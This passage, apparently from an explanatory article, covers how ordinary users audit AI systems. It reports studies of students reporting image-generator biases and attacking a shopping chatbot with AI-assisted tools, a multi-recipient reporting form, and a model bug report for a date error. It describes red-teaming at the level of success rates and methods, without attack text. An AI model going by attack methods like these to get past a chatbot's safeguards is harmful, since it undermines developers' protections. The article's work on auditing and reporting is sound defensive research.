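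The 45 students tested for 40 minutes and then had three weeks to use a discussion forum. They produced 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. The website offered examples of biases that experts had found, and students who looked at more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried. But some students copied the examples closely. Although the site pointed out neglected subjects, 69% of the labels for affected groups were race or gender.

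The researchers then paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the student considered the result harmful, and most of the disagreement came from unclear writing. But in a few cases, the whole research team understood a report that most checkers did not. The researchers suspect these reports came from members of groups that few of the checkers belonged to.

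Seventeen students posted 62 comments on the forum, some of which expressed surprise at what others had found. Practitioners liked the surprised comments because they suggested which failures would attract attention on Twitter or in the press. This could help a company avoid embarrassment, but it would do little for people harmed by unsurprising failures.

All ten practitioners who reviewed the reports found them useful, but the reports were about another company's image generator, and the study did not track whether any of them led to a fix. It also had no comparison group working without the WeAudit website, so it can't show how much the site improved the reports.

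### Sharing the work with AI

Park and colleagues compared testing with and without AI tools in their September 2026 study of the shopping chatbot. Each of the 71 students tested it for 12 minutes with the tools and 12 without. The tools also drafted the reports, but the students decided which messages to send to the chatbot, what counted as a failure and which reports to submit.

The tools raised the average success rate. Thirty students did better with them, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Individuals tried a wider range of approaches with the tools, but the group had already covered every type of approach without them, so the tools mainly spread known approaches among more people.

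The students relied heavily on the tools' labels. One tool flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted sessions, and students chose the same failure type as the tool in 264 of those. Yet they counted only 51 attacks as successful, so they seem to have left many of the tool's labels in place even when they did not think the attack had worked.

The students also rated 43% of the exchanges that involved AI help as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the others. The tools may have helped them find worse failures or led them to rate failures as more severe. The students judged their own success too, so part of the rise in the success rate may also reflect a change in their judgment. Independent judges who did not know which exchanges had involved AI help could have separated the two effects.

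Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One admitted to not having "spent much time actually thinking about it". The typical report grew from 16 words to 52, but the longer version may tell a company more about what the AI generated than about what the user thought. This defeats much of the purpose of asking users, who know things the company doesn't.

Four practitioners then examined the records. They disagreed about what to fix first. One put privacy and fairness problems ahead of all others, however rare they were, while another considered severity before frequency. They wanted to know what the students had tested as well as what had failed, and the system let them see unsuccessful attempts. One asked whether staff could replay a successful attack after a repair to see if it still worked. They also wanted to check the AI testing tools, because a change in those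 tools might make a chatbot appear to improve.

Better reports still have to reach the right people. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a form with six compulsory fields, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A user fills it in once and can then download the report or send it to several developers, security organisations and databases at once, though each recipient must still decide whether to act.

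### A report that someone can use

Ordinary users need no special tools to supply much of what practitioners want. The invented report below describes an everyday error that is safe to publish. A report on a working jailbreak should contain the same details but go privately to the chatbot's maker.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | "My train leaves at 23:40 on Friday and takes 50 minutes. On what day do I arrive?" |
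| Model | Name and version as shown in the menu; free service, on the website; extra thinking time off |
| Date and place | 1 December 2026, United Kingdom |
| Conditions | New conversation for each try; memory and web search off |
| Number of tries | 50, chosen beforehand |
| Number of failures | 6 replies said Friday; 43 said Saturday; 1 was unclear |
| Why the output is wrong | Fifty minutes after 23:40 is 00:30, so the train arrives on Saturday |
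| Possible harm | Someone could book a taxi or a hotel for the wrong day |
| Comparison | With a departure at 22:40, all 50 replies correctly said Friday |
| Attached | All 100 replies, including the correct ones |

The chatbot failed on 6 of 50 tries with this prompt, or 12%. With so few tries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%, but the maker now knows that the error recurs and is not the usual answer. The comparison suggests that the chatbot has trouble when a journey passes midnight. If the departure time made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

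After a repair, the maker can send the same prompt another 50 times. If the failure rate were still 12%, the chance of getting 50 correct replies would be about one in 600. The maker should also try other times and wordings, in case the repair works only for this sentence.
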